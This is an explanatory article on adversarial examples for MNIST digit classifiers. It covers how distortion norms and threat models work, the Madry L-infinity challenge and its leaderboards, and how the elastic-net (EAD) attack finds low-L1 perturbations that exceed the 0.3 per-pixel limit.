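# Is an L-infinity limit an adequate threat model for adversarial examples? The MNIST challenge and attacks that relax its norm

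## Adversarial examples, norms and threat models

An adversarial example is an input altered to make a machine-learning model misclassify it, although a person still sees the same thing in it. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took images that a neural network classified correctly, searched for the smallest alteration that would change its answer, and found a tiny one for every image they tried. When they covered handwritten digits in random noise so heavy that a person could hardly read them, 51% were still classified correctly, but adversarial changes less than a tenth as strong reduced accuracy to zero.

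The definition needs some limit on the change. Otherwise an attacker could replace a picture of a 3 with a picture of an 8, and a model that answered 8 would be correct. Researchers most often limit the change by L-infinity, the largest change to any single pixel. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained a digit classifier to withstand such changes and challenged other researchers to fool it without changing any pixel by more than 0.3. Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with $L_1$-based Adversarial Examples*, reported that an attack without this limit fools the classifier with changes they judged visually small. They concluded that L-infinity should not be the only measure of visual distortion, meaning how much an alteration changes what a person sees.

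### Four ways to measure a change

The images in this dispute come from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits from 0 to 9. Each image is a grey-scale square of 28 by 28 pixels, stored as 784 numbers, here scaled from 0 to 1. Most of these numbers are close to 0 or 1. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) note in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that a pixel roughly records "ink" or "no ink".

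Write $x$ for the original image, $x'$ for the altered one and $\delta = x' - x$ for the list of 784 pixel changes. Four measures of the size of $\delta$ are in common use:

$$\|\delta\|_0 = \text{the number of pixels } i \text{ with } \delta_i \neq 0$$

$$\|\delta\|_1 = \sum_i |\delta_i| \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2} \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|$$

L0 distortion counts the altered pixels and ignores how far each one moved. L1 adds up the absolute changes. L2 is ordinary straight-line distance, which weighs one large change more heavily than several small ones with the same total. L-infinity ignores everything except the largest change. L1 and L2 are both cases of a general formula, $\|\delta\|_p = (\sum_i |\delta_i|^p)^{1/p}$, and L-infinity is what the formula approaches as $p$ grows and the largest entry swamps the rest. (L0 is not strictly a norm, since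 doubling every change leaves the count where it was, but the literature groups it with the others.)

Two alterations of the same digit show how much the measures can differ. An attacker could flip ten pixels completely between black and white, or shift all 784 pixels by 0.3.

| Alteration | L0 | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten pixels changed by 1 | 10 | 10 | 3.16 | 1 |
| All 784 pixels changed by 0.3 | 784 | 235.2 | 8.4 | 0.3 |

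Flipping ten pixels completely is a much smaller change than shifting every pixel by 0.3 when measured by L0, L1 or L2, but more than three times larger when measured by L-infinity. An L-infinity limit of 0.3 therefore forbids flipping the ten pixels but permits altering the whole image. Using L2 instead does not solve the problem, because an L2 limit of 8.4, just wide enough to permit the 0.3 shift everywhere, would also let an attacker flip any 70 pixels completely.

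None of the four measures depends on where the changed pixels are. All four have the same values whether ten flipped pixels are scattered over the background, where they look like specks of dirt, or lined up in a row, where they might close the top of a 4 and make it read as a 9.

### What a threat model states

A threat model specifies an attacker's goals, knowledge and permitted actions. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats it as part of the defence itself, for a reason that applies even to researchers with no interest in security. Without a specified attacker, the claim that a model is robust is often either impossible to refute or trivially easy to refute, and an experiment teaches little in either case.

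An untargeted attack on a digit classifier succeeds if the model assigns any of the nine wrong labels. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model assigns the wrong label the attacker chose in advance, so a 4 meant to pass as a 9 is a failure if the model calls it a 1. The difficulty of a targeted attack also depends on which label is chosen. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) reports results for targeted attacks using a randomly chosen wrong class, the easiest one and the hardest one.

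The attack success rate is the share of attacked images that the model misclassifies or, in a targeted attack, assigns to the attacker's chosen class. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly under attack within a stated budget $\varepsilon$, the largest distortion the attacker may use. One figure does not always convert into the other. An attack that looks for the smallest sufficient change has no fixed budget, so its success rate means little unless the researcher also reports how much distortion the successful images needed. *Physical AI* (2026), a recent survey of that field, cautions more generally against comparing success rates across different threat models or goals.

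A threat model also specifies what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the model completely, including its internal parameters, and can compute its gradients, which give the rate at which the model's error rises or falls as each pixel changes. A black-box attacker lacks this knowledge but may be able to submit images and read back labels or probabilities, sometimes with a limit on the number of queries. NIST (2025), the standards agency of the United States, uses the same terms in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. According to *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), a convincing threat model grants the attacker at least knowledge of the model's architecture and training algorithm, and the ability to query the model. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming full knowledge, because a defence that holds against a fully informed attacker also holds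 against a less informed one, but not necessarily the reverse.

An attacker who can neither inspect nor query a model can still use a transfer attack, in which they build an adversarial example on one model, the source, and use it on another, the target. Szegedy and colleagues found that this works to a degree even between networks of different sizes. They built examples that all fooled a network with two hidden layers of 200 units, and a network with two hidden layers of 100 units got 20.3% of them wrong. In the other direction, the figure was only 6.6%. Stronger random noise caused no errors on either network, so the size of the adversarial changes alone does not explain the errors.

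An attacker who can query a target can train a substitute model on its answers and attack the substitute, as Carlini and Wagner note. If the target's owner forbids queries, the attacker can instead craft one example against several source models at once, in the hope that it will also fool the target, as Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017) point out in *EAD*. Sharma and Chen attacked the Mądry classifier with examples transferred from undefended models.

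### Why the permitted changes form a ball

The last part of a threat model is the set of changes the attacker may make. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, describe a whole range of possibilities. At the strict end, the attacker receives an image and may change it only in ways nobody could detect. Further along, the attacker may alter it visibly so long as the content survives, or may compose a fresh input that merely has to look unsuspicious or carry a certain payload, as a spam image does. At the loose end there are no constraints at all. Nearly every defence paper they surveyed used one rule, which fits none of these descriptions exactly. The attacker receives an image from the dataset and may move it anywhere within a ball:

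$$B_\varepsilon(x) = \{\, x' \in [0,1]^{784} : \|x' - x\| \le \varepsilon \,\}$$

The shape of the ball depends on the norm, and in L2 it is round. In L1 it is a diamond whose corners are the changes that put the entire allowed change into a single pixel. In L-infinity it is a box whose corners are the changes that move every pixel by the maximum amount, so an attacker has no reason to leave any pixel unchanged. In each case the defender assumes that no image inside the ball belongs to a different class from the original, so any change of label inside the ball is the model's mistake.

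Researchers put up with such an artificial rule mainly because they can compute with it. Given a loss $L$ that measures how wrong the model $f$ is about an image with true label $y$, Carlini and colleagues write robustness as the average worst case:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{x' \in B_\varepsilon(x)} L(f(x'), y)\right]$$

An attacker can approximate the inner maximum by following the gradient uphill and, whenever a step leaves the L-infinity box, clipping each pixel back to the nearest permitted value. Nobody has a comparable operation for the set of all images that a person would still read as a 3. Gilmer and colleagues point out that computing the exact maximum is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known method does it efficiently in every case. Any adversarial example an attack finds is therefore real, but an attack may be too weak to find one that exists.

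A proof that the label stays constant throughout the ball can close that gap, because it rules out every attack inside the ball, including those not yet invented. Carlini and Wagner describe this approach as sound but much harder to carry out. Both proofs and comparisons between papers depend on the set having exact boundaries. Two defences tested on the same images, in the same norm and at the same $\varepsilon$, have been tested on the same problem. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) credits formal constraints of this kind with giving robustness research a consistent basis for comparison.

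### Where the L-infinity convention came from

Any norm would have these advantages. Szegedy and colleagues minimised L2, and other early work used L0. L-infinity became prominent largely because of the fast gradient sign method, an attack that Goodfellow and colleagues derived from a simple observation about linear models.

A linear classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. If no pixel may change by more than $\varepsilon$, the attacker can increase this sum the most by raising every pixel with a positive weight by $\varepsilon$ and lowering every pixel with a negative weight by $\varepsilon$. This shifts the sum by $\varepsilon m n$, where $n$ is the number of pixels and $m$ is the average size of a weight. The shift grows in proportion to the number of pixels, while the L-infinity distortion stays at $\varepsilon$. On MNIST, where $n = 784$, an $\varepsilon$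 of 0.25 shifts the sum by $196m$, whereas changing one pixel of average weight by 0.25 shifts it by $0.25m$.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same trick to work on them, with the gradient standing in for the weights:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y))$$

Here $J$ is the loss used in training and $\theta$ is the network's parameters. The attack is called "fast" because it needs only one gradient computation. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) observes that it in effect measures the change by L-infinity, because it perturbs every pixel with the same strength. At $\varepsilon = 0.25$ on the MNIST test images, the attack produced an error rate of 99.9% in a simple linear classifier and 89.4% in a neural network. The neural network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%.

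Goodfellow and colleagues then trained the same kind of network on a mixture of clean and attacked images, an early form of adversarial training. The error rate under attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, which corresponds to a robust accuracy of 82.1%. But examples built on the original network and transferred to the newly trained one caused a 19.6% error rate, slightly higher than the white-box attack did. A white-box attacker could have used those transferred images too, so the 82.1% overstated the network's robustness. Gilmer and colleagues call it hardness inversion when a model appears more robust against a stronger attacker, and they treat it as a sign of an incomplete evaluation. Robust accuracy measured by attacking a model can be too high if the attack is weak.

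The original argument for L-infinity was narrower than its later use. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that digital images often store each pixel in 8 bits and discard anything finer than 1/255 of the scale, and they reasoned that a classifier should not respond to a change that stays below this precision at every pixel. That justifies a budget of about 0.004. Their MNIST budget of 0.25 is about 64 times as large, and they justified it instead on the grounds that the digits are nearly binary and people can read the altered ones without difficulty. Mądry and colleagues made the perceptual aim explicit. They wanted the permitted set to capture similarity as people perceive it, adopted the L-infinity ball as a natural notion already in use, and left more comprehensive notions to future research. Carlini and Wagner said that no such measure of similarity is perfect and declined to say which is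 best.

A limit can miss that aim by being too wide or too narrow. It is too wide if it lets an attacker change every pixel by more than 0.5, because, as Mądry and colleagues note, the attacker can then turn any image into the same uniform grey, and no classifier could tell the digits apart. It is too narrow if it excludes changes that a person would barely notice, because high robust accuracy then gives no assurance about those changes. A single budget in a single norm can be both too wide and too narrow. Researchers also disagree about whether the limit has to describe real attackers or only set the terms of a test.

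## The MNIST challenge and its limit of 0.3 per pixel

Most defences before 2017 came with evidence that they stopped certain known attacks, but nobody could say whether they would stop new ones. Mądry and colleagues instead began by defining the set of changes an attacker may make, then trained a network to withstand every change in that set.

### The saddle-point objective

Ordinary training looks for weights $\theta$ that make the average loss on the training images small. Mądry's group looked instead for weights that make the average worst-case loss small:

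$$\min_\theta \rho(\theta), \qquad \rho(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of permitted changes, which for MNIST contains every $\delta$ with no entry larger than 0.3 in absolute value. $L$ is the cross-entropy loss, which rises as the network assigns less probability to the correct label $y$. The inner maximisation is an attack on a network with fixed weights, and the outer minimisation is training against that attack. Together they form a saddle-point problem, whose solution is a minimum over the weights and a maximum over $\delta$. Problems of this form go back to Abraham Wald's work in statistics in the 1930s and 1940s.

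If the objective's inner maximum is small enough for an image, no permitted change to that image can fool the network. This guarantee requires the true maximum, which is infeasible to compute, so Mądry's group needed an attack that could approximate it well enough.

### Projected gradient descent

The attack they chose, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeats the fast gradient sign method in small steps:

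$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^t + \alpha \, \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\right)$$

The attack begins at a random point inside the box of permitted images. At each step it computes the gradient and moves every pixel up or down by $\alpha$, whichever raises the loss. The projection $\Pi$ then clips every pixel back into its permitted range. A background pixel of value 0 may end anywhere from 0 to 0.3, since no pixel can go below 0, and a fully inked pixel may end anywhere from 0.7 to 1.

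For MNIST the group used 40 steps of 0.01, so a pixel can move by up to 0.4 in total. That is enough to cross the full range of 0.3 allowed for a black or white pixel, but not the range of 0.6 allowed for a mid-grey one.

In adversarial training, the program runs PGD against the current weights for each batch of training images, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered images, which keep their correct labels. Danskin's theorem gives some reason to expect this to work. It implies that, for smooth functions, adjusting the weights to reduce the loss at the worst permitted image also reduces the worst-case loss. The theorem does not strictly apply here, because the network contains units whose slope changes abruptly and because PGD finds only approximate maxima. Mądry and colleagues relied on the observation that the loss on attacked images fell steadily during training.

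Training against a weaker attack gives a much worse result. An MNIST network of the same size, trained against the fast gradient sign method, correctly classified 99.9% of the images altered by that method, more than the 92.9% of unaltered images it classified correctly. Its accuracy against PGD was 0.0%. The single-step attack produces such a restricted set of patterns that the network had learned them.

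A network might also learn to resist PGD but fall to a slightly better attack. To check this, the group ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The runs ended at many points far apart from one another but reached similar losses, with no outliers. The group conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients of the loss with respect to the input would find much higher losses than PGD does. If so, a network robust to PGD would be robust to every such "first-order" attack.

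They conceded that isolated points of much higher loss might exist, but argued that gradient methods would struggle to find them. They compared this to cryptography, where a system counts as secure if no attacker can break it in a realistic amount of computing time. The conjecture is about how an attacker searches $\mathcal{S}$, so it gives no reason to expect robustness to images outside $\mathcal{S}$.

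### The Madry model

The network is small. Its two convolutional layers slide small grids of weights, called filters, across the image, with 32 filters in the first layer and 64 in the second. After each of these layers, the network keeps only the largest value in every 2-by-2 block. A final hidden layer has 1,024 units. With ordinary training, the network classified 99.2% of the test images correctly, but only 6.4% after a fast gradient sign attack with a budget of 0.3.

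Adversarial training of the same architecture produced what became known as the Madry model. Mądry and colleagues reported an accuracy of 98.8% on unaltered images and 95.6% under the fast gradient sign method. Accuracy was 93.2% under the 40-step PGD attack used in training, and 89.3% when PGD ran for 100 steps from 20 random starts. Much smaller networks trained this way assigned every image to the same class, although ordinary training worked on them.

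Because the model is small, the group could inspect its weights and see part of how it resists attack. Only 3 of the 32 filters in the first layer do anything, and each of these has a single non-zero weight. Such a filter computes

$$\text{ReLU}(\alpha x - \beta) = \max(0,\ \alpha x - \beta)$$

for each pixel $x$, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants the network has learned ($\alpha$ here has nothing to do with the step size of PGD). Its output is zero for every pixel below a threshold. If that threshold is above 0.3, an attacker can raise a black background pixel by the full permitted amount and the filter's output will still be zero. Since most of an MNIST image is black background, this disposes of a large part of what an attacker can do within the limit.

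The thresholds do not fully explain the model's robustness. When the group built these features into a network by hand and skipped adversarial training, PGD fooled it on every test image. Mądry and colleagues suggest that the thresholds are tuned to the exact budget used in training, which would explain why the model's accuracy drops sharply just outside the limit. On CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs, accuracy instead declined smoothly as the budget grew. The defence was also far weaker there, with 45.8% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack that could change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

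Sharma and Chen found that training the MNIST network with a larger perturbation limit did not increase the perturbation size at which its accuracy drops sharply.

### The rules of the contest

In June 2017 the group invited other researchers to attack the model. It published the training code and the architecture but kept the weights and the random seed used in training secret. Competitors could download two other networks, one trained the same way from different random starting weights and one trained ordinarily. The group also published a cryptographic hash of the secret file, so that anyone could later check that the weights it released were the ones competitors had attacked.

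A submission was a table of 10,000 rows and 784 columns, with each row holding an altered version of one image from the MNIST test set. Every value had to lie between 0 and 1, and each pixel could change independently by up to 0.3. The group ran the secret model on the submitted images and sent back its predictions and overall accuracy. Any wrong label counted as a success for the attacker, so the attack was untargeted.

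These rules define a complete threat model. Competitors had no direct access to the secret model, so they had to use transfer attacks.

The first entries date from 28 June 2017. The group planned to run the contest for about two months but extended it in September because interest had grown. It stopped accepting black-box submissions on 15 October and released the secret weights on 19 October. On 6 November it opened a second leaderboard for white-box attacks on the same model, which stayed open until 3 May 2022. Sharma and Chen published their criticism in October 2017 and presented it in 2018 at a workshop of ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

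### What the attacks achieved

The leaderboards rank attacks by the model's accuracy on the altered images, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. The group seeded both with standard attacks as reference points. These are some of the main entries:

| Leaderboard | Attack | Date | Model accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | PGD on the public adversarially trained network | 28 June 2017 | 97.79% |
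| Black-box | PGD on the public ordinarily trained network | 28 June 2017 | 96.81% |
| Black-box | PGD on three adversarially trained copies | 5 July 2017 | 93.54% |
| Black-box | AdvGAN | 25 September 2017 | 92.76% |
| White-box | PGD, 100 steps, one start | 6 November 2017 | 92.52% |
| White-box | PGD, 100 steps, 50 random starts | 6 November 2017 | 89.62% |
| White-box | Distributionally Adversarial Attack | 13 August 2018 | 88.79% |
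| White-box | Square Attack | 14 January 2020 | 88.25% |
| White-box | Guided Local Attack | 30 August 2021 | 88.00% |

The black-box contest produced better attacks than Mądry and colleagues had found. Their own transfer tests had never pushed accuracy below 95.4%. Florian Tramèr got it down to 93.54% by training three copies of the defended network and attacking all of them at once, after an attack on a single copy had barely worked.

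The winning entry came from Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*. Their method, AdvGAN, trains one network to produce the alteration and a second to tell altered images from real ones. The first network is trained to fool both the classifier and the second network, with a penalty if the alteration's L2 distortion exceeds a chosen bound. Once trained, it can alter a new image almost instantly, without further access to the classifier. AdvGAN reduced the secret model's accuracy to 92.76%, or 724 errors on 10,000 images. On the public adversarially trained network, whose weights Xiao and colleagues knew, it reduced accuracy to 88.93%. They had designed the method to make realistic-looking images, but the contest scored entries within the limit of 0.3 only by the model's accuracy.

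A later black-box attack did somewhat better with more access. *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* (2019) treated the released model as a black box and allowed the attacker up to 5,000 queries per image. The attack reduced the model's accuracy to 91.47% and needed 233 queries on average when it succeeded. Competitors in 2017 could not query the model, so this result does not show that the attack would have won the original contest.

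The white-box results are the better test of the defence because the attacker knows everything about the model. On the day the leaderboard opened, PGD with 50 random starts reduced the model's accuracy to 89.62%. Nearly four years later, the best attack reduced it to 88.00%, a difference of 1.62 percentage points, or 162 more misclassified images out of 10,000. The last improvements were tiny, as the next two best entries were 88.04% and 88.06%.

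The 88.00% is only an upper bound on the model's accuracy under attack, since a better attack could still lower it. But researchers with full knowledge of the model competed on a public ranking for years and kept getting nearly the same number, so the defence held within its limit of 0.3 per pixel.

The record also mostly supports the group's confidence in PGD, although a single run overstates the model's robustness. One run left accuracy at 92.52%, about 4.5 points higher than under the best attack now known, and 50 random starts found another 290 images that the model got wrong. The runs may well reach similar losses, as the group observed, but an attacker needs only one of the 50 to make the model misclassify an image.

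### What the limit admits and what it shuts out

All these results concern images inside the box. Because the rule does not limit how many pixels change, it favours attacks that spread a moderate change over the whole image. A competitor may cover the background with grey speckle of up to 0.3 and fade the ink by the same amount.

The rule forbids complete flips of single pixels, but also some changes that nobody would consider damage to the image. For example, moving a digit sideways by one pixel turns background into ink along one edge of each stroke and ink into background along the other, so many pixels change by far more than 0.3.

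Someone whose attack changes a few pixels by large amounts could still enter the contest by scaling the changes down. If the attack flips ten pixels completely, each change would have to shrink from 1 to 0.3, which cuts the L1 distortion from 10 to 3. An attack that shifts every pixel can reach 235.2. The thresholds in the model's first layer can also filter out a background pixel raised to 0.3, but not one raised to 1. A poor score for the scaled-down attack would therefore be very weak evidence of the model's robustness to the original.

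Attacks that generate a new image from scratch fit the rule even less well. *Customizing an Adversarial Example Generator with Class-Conditional GANs* (2018) describes such an attack and says that it can hardly respect a limit on changes to an original image, and by design should not. The paper still tests the attack on the challenge's classifier and compares its success rate with those on the leaderboard, while admitting that the comparison is somewhat unfair. It interprets the 0.3 limit as a way to prevent visible distortion, and reports a visual check of a sample of 100 generated digits to see whether people could still recognise them.

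Sharma and Chen objected on similar grounds, arguing that the rule greatly weakens any attack not designed around L-infinity and that a real attacker would have no reason to obey it. The attack they had in mind keeps the sum of the pixel changes small, without a separate limit on each pixel.

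## How the elastic-net attack works

Chen and colleagues designed the elastic-net attack (EAD) to find an image that a model assigns to a chosen wrong class while keeping a mixture of L1 and L2 distortion as small as possible. The attack sets no upper limit on distortion and only requires pixel values to stay between 0 and 1.

### The objective

For an original image $x$ with $p$ pixels and a target class $t$, the attack looks for the altered image $x'$ that solves

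$$\min_{x'} \; c \cdot f(x', t) + \beta \|x' - x\|_1 + \|x' - x\|_2^2 \qquad \text{subject to } x' \in [0,1]^p$$

The first term measures how far the model is from choosing class $t$, and the other two measure how much the image has changed. A larger $c$ gives more weight to fooling the model, and a larger $\beta$ gives more weight to L1 relative to squared L2. Statisticians call this mixture of penalties an elastic net and use it to select relevant variables from many candidates.

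The two penalties differ most for tiny changes. If a pixel has already moved by $\delta$, moving it slightly further increases the squared L2 term at a rate of $2|\delta|$, which is zero for an untouched pixel. Under squared L2 alone, the attack therefore benefits from changing every pixel that influences the model, at least slightly. The L1 term increases at the constant rate $\beta$, even for an untouched pixel, so the attack leaves a pixel unchanged if its influence is too small to outweigh that increase.

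The loss $f$ uses the model's logits, the raw scores $Z_j$ that it computes for each class $j$ before turning them into probabilities:

$$f(x', t) = \max\left\{\max_{j \neq t} Z_j(x') - Z_t(x'),\; -\kappa\right\}$$

Suppose the target is 9, and the model gives an altered 4 a logit of 7 for class 4 and 5 for class 9. Then $f$ is 2. Once the logit for 9 is the highest, the difference is negative and the image fools the model. (For an untargeted attack, $f$ is instead the correct class's logit minus the highest of the others, again with a floor of $-\kappa$.)

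The parameter $\kappa$, called the confidence, determines how far $f$ can fall. With $\kappa = 0$, $f$ stops falling once the target class's logit equals the highest of the other logits. With $\kappa = 10$, $f$ falls until the target's logit leads by 10. The model then assigns the target about 22,000 times the probability of the runner-up, because probabilities grow exponentially with logits. A larger lead requires a larger change to the image, but it also leaves more margin for error when the attacker uses the image on a different model. Sharma and Chen describe $\kappa$ as a margin between probabilities, but the formula subtracts logits, which is why $\kappa$ can be as high as 50 or 70.

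Both $f$ and $\kappa$ come from Carlini and Wagner, who compared seven candidate loss functions. Cross-entropy, the loss most often suggested in earlier work, performed worst. Its gradient averaged about one millionth near the original image but one half at the closest adversarial example, so no single value of $c$ suited the whole search. Logits change almost linearly between these two points, so a constant $c$ can work.

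Setting $\beta$ to 0 removes the L1 term and leaves the problem that the Carlini–Wagner L2 attack solves. In Carlini and Wagner's test, that attack succeeded on all 1,000 MNIST images, with an average L2 distortion of 1.76 for randomly chosen target classes. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes the Carlini–Wagner attacks as slower but more powerful than the fast gradient sign method, and often a stronger benchmark for defences. The EAD paper's code, IBM's *EAD-Attack*, builds on Carlini and Wagner's program.

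### The algorithm

The two attacks solve their optimization problems differently. Carlini and Wagner wrote each pixel as $\frac{1}{2}(\tanh(w) + 1)$, which lies between 0 and 1 for any $w$, and searched over $w$. Chen and colleagues tried this with the L1 term included and found that $\beta$ made almost no difference. Raising it from 0 to 0.01 cut the average L1 distortion on MNIST only from 22.46 to 22.27.

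The elastic-net attack instead uses the iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm (ISTA), which handles the L1 term in a separate step. With ISTA, L1 distortion fell from 22.63 to 13.56 over the same range of $\beta$.

The search starts at the original image, so $x^{(0)} = v^{(0)} = x$, and repeats three operations:

$$z = v^{(k)} - \alpha_k \nabla g(v^{(k)})$$

$$x^{(k+1)} = S_\beta(z)$$

$$v^{(k+1)} = x^{(k+1)} + \frac{k}{k+3}\left(x^{(k+1)} - x^{(k)}\right)$$

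The first is an ordinary gradient step of size $\alpha_k$ on $g$, which contains every part of the objective except the L1 term. It gives each pixel a provisional value $z_i$, which differs from the original by $d_i = z_i - x_i$.

The second operation, shrinkage-thresholding, replaces each proposed change with

$$\begin{cases} d_i - \beta & \text{if } d_i > \beta \\ 0 & \text{if } |d_i| \le \beta \\ d_i + \beta & \text{if } d_i < -\beta \end{cases}$$

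and clips the pixel to the range from 0 to 1. With $\beta = 0.01$, a proposed change of 0.35 to a black pixel becomes 0.34, while a proposed change of 0.004 becomes 0. If the gradient step moves a pixel from 0.9 to 1.2, shrinkage brings it back to 1.19 and clipping to 1.

Shrinkage happens at every iteration, so a change lasts only if the gradient keeps renewing it. If we ignore momentum, a pixel whose value has changed by 0.34 returns to its original value within 34 iterations once changing it no longer helps to fool the model.

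The third operation adds momentum by carrying the search further in the direction it has just moved. The factor $k/(k+3)$ starts at 0 and reaches 0.9 at $k = 27$. Momentum turns ISTA into a faster version called FISTA. *A Fast Iterative Shrinkage-Thresholding Algorithm for Linear Inverse Problems* (Beck and Teboulle, 2009) proved that FISTA's error shrinks at least as fast as $1/k^2$, compared with $1/k$ for ISTA. The proof covers convex functions, which have no misleading local minima. A neural network's loss is not convex, so the guarantee does not extend to EAD, where momentum is only a sensible heuristic.

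These steps require a value of $c$. Carlini and Wagner found that their attack rarely succeeded on MNIST with $c$ below 0.1, and that with $c$ above 1 it always succeeded but changed the image more than necessary. EAD therefore searches for a suitable $c$ for each image. In the version of EAD in Torchattacks, an open-source library of attacks, $c$ starts at 0.001 and rises tenfold after each failure. If 0.1 fails and 1 succeeds, the program next tries the midpoint, 0.55, and continues halving the interval. Chen and colleagues allowed nine values of $c$ with 1,000 iterations each, or 9,000 gradient computations per image.

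EAD may find many images that fool the model during its search, and it uses a decision rule to select one. With the elastic-net rule, it selects the image with the smallest $\beta\|\delta\|_1 + \|\delta\|_2^2$, where $\delta$ is the list of pixel changes, and with the L1 rule, the one with the smallest L1 distortion, $\|\delta\|_1$.

### A threshold that leaves out the step size

Textbook ISTA, as Beck and Teboulle derive it, shrinks each change by the step size times the L1 weight $\beta$, whereas EAD shrinks it by $\beta$ alone. The step size starts at 0.01, so EAD's threshold is initially 100 times larger. With $\beta = 0.01$, the textbook threshold would start at 0.0001, so a change of 0.35 would become 0.3499 and a change of 0.004 would become 0.0039.

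Chen and colleagues use the threshold $\beta$ in both their algorithm and their proof that the algorithm is optimal, so it is not a misprint in one formula. In the proof, they derive the shrinkage as if the step size were 1, then apply it after a gradient step of size $\alpha_k$. Torchattacks also uses $\beta$ alone.

This gives L1 more weight than it has in the stated objective. For a changed pixel to settle at a value strictly between 0 and 1, the gradient step must exactly cancel the shrinkage, which requires a gradient of size $\beta/\alpha_k$ rather than the $\beta$ of the stated problem. The algorithm therefore effectively weights L1 by $\beta/\alpha_k$. In a run with $\beta = 0.01$, this weight starts at 1 rather than 0.01 and grows as the step size $\alpha_k$ decays.

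The reported distortions fit this account. For the easiest target class on MNIST, raising $\beta$ from 0 to 0.001 cut average L1 from 14.04 to 9.81 and raised average L2 from 1.369 to 1.427. If L1 really had a weight of 0.001, this would be a bad trade, since it saves about 0.004 on the L1 term and adds about 0.16 to squared L2. With a weight of 0.1, which is $\beta$ divided by the initial step size, it saves 0.42 and is well worth making. (The calculation is rough, because it squares an average instead of averaging squares.)

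The adversarial examples are still valid, because the program checks each image against the model and researchers measure its distortion directly. But $\beta$ is better understood as a setting of the program than as the weight in the formula. Using the textbook threshold with the same $\beta$ would spread the changes over more pixels.

### Why a small L1 goes with a large L-infinity

A model with four input pixels shows why EAD's examples exceed an L-infinity limit so easily. Suppose the model's score is a weighted sum of the pixels, with weights 4, 2, 1 and 1. All four pixels start at 0, and an attacker must raise the score by 2 to change the label.

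To keep the largest change small, the attacker should use every pixel equally. The weights add up to 8, so a change of 0.25 everywhere is enough. To keep the sum of changes small, the attacker should put everything into the first pixel, which raises the score by 4 for each unit of change. No other pixel raises it by more than 2. A change of 0.5 to the first pixel does the job alone. The smallest L2 distortion comes from changing each pixel in proportion to its weight. The elastic net gives a result between the L1 and L2 solutions, shown here with a true L1 weight of 0.5:

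| Quantity minimised | Pixel changes | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| L2 | 0.36, 0.18, 0.09, 0.09 | 0.73 | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| Elastic net | 0.45, 0.10, 0, 0 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| L1 | 0.50, 0, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Halving the L1 distortion doubles the L-infinity distortion. Under a limit of 0.3 per pixel, only the first of these four attacks would be allowed, even though it has the largest L1 distortion and ties for the largest L2 distortion.

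Pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, which changes the L1 solution when the attacker needs a larger shift. To raise the score by 5, the attacker can move the first pixel all the way to 1, which adds 4, but must then change the next most influential pixel by 0.5. L-infinity is then at its maximum, and any further change adds only to L1 and L2.

A real network's gradient changes as the image changes, but EAD shows the same pattern on MNIST. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, raising $\beta$ from 0 to 0.01 reduced the average L1 distortion from 22.63 to 13.56, but increased the average L-infinity distortion from 0.512 to 0.852 and the average L2 distortion from 1.953 to 2.395.

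L-infinity is also awkward to use as a penalty. Carlini and Wagner tried it in place of L2 and found that the search got stuck, because the penalty acts only on the largest change. If one pixel has changed by 0.5 and another by slightly less, a step that reduces the first can increase the second without being penalised, and the next step does the reverse. They instead penalised every change above a ceiling and lowered the ceiling by a tenth each time all the changes were below it.

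### The original experiments

Chen and colleagues first compared EAD with other attacks on undefended networks. One rival was the iterative fast gradient method, which resembles PGD without a random start and which they ran in L1, L2 and L-infinity versions. These are the averages for 1,000 MNIST images with a randomly chosen wrong class as the target and $\beta = 0.001$ for EAD:

| Attack | Success rate | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
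|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner L2 | 100% | 22.46 | 1.972 | 0.514 |
| Iterative gradient, L1 | 100% | 32.94 | 2.606 | 0.591 |
| Iterative gradient, L2 | 100% | 30.32 | 2.410 | 0.561 |
| Iterative gradient, L-infinity | 100% | 71.39 | 3.472 | 0.227 |
| EAD, elastic-net rule | 100% | 17.40 | 2.001 | 0.594 |
| EAD, L1 rule | 100% | 14.11 | 2.211 | 0.768 |

Every attack always succeeded, so the results differ only in distortion. As in the four-pixel example, EAD has the lowest L1 distortion, Carlini–Wagner the lowest L2, and the L-infinity attack the lowest L-infinity. EAD's total change of 14.11, with a peak of 0.768, could fit into about 18 pixels, whereas the L-infinity attack's total of 71.39, with a peak of 0.227, needs over 300.

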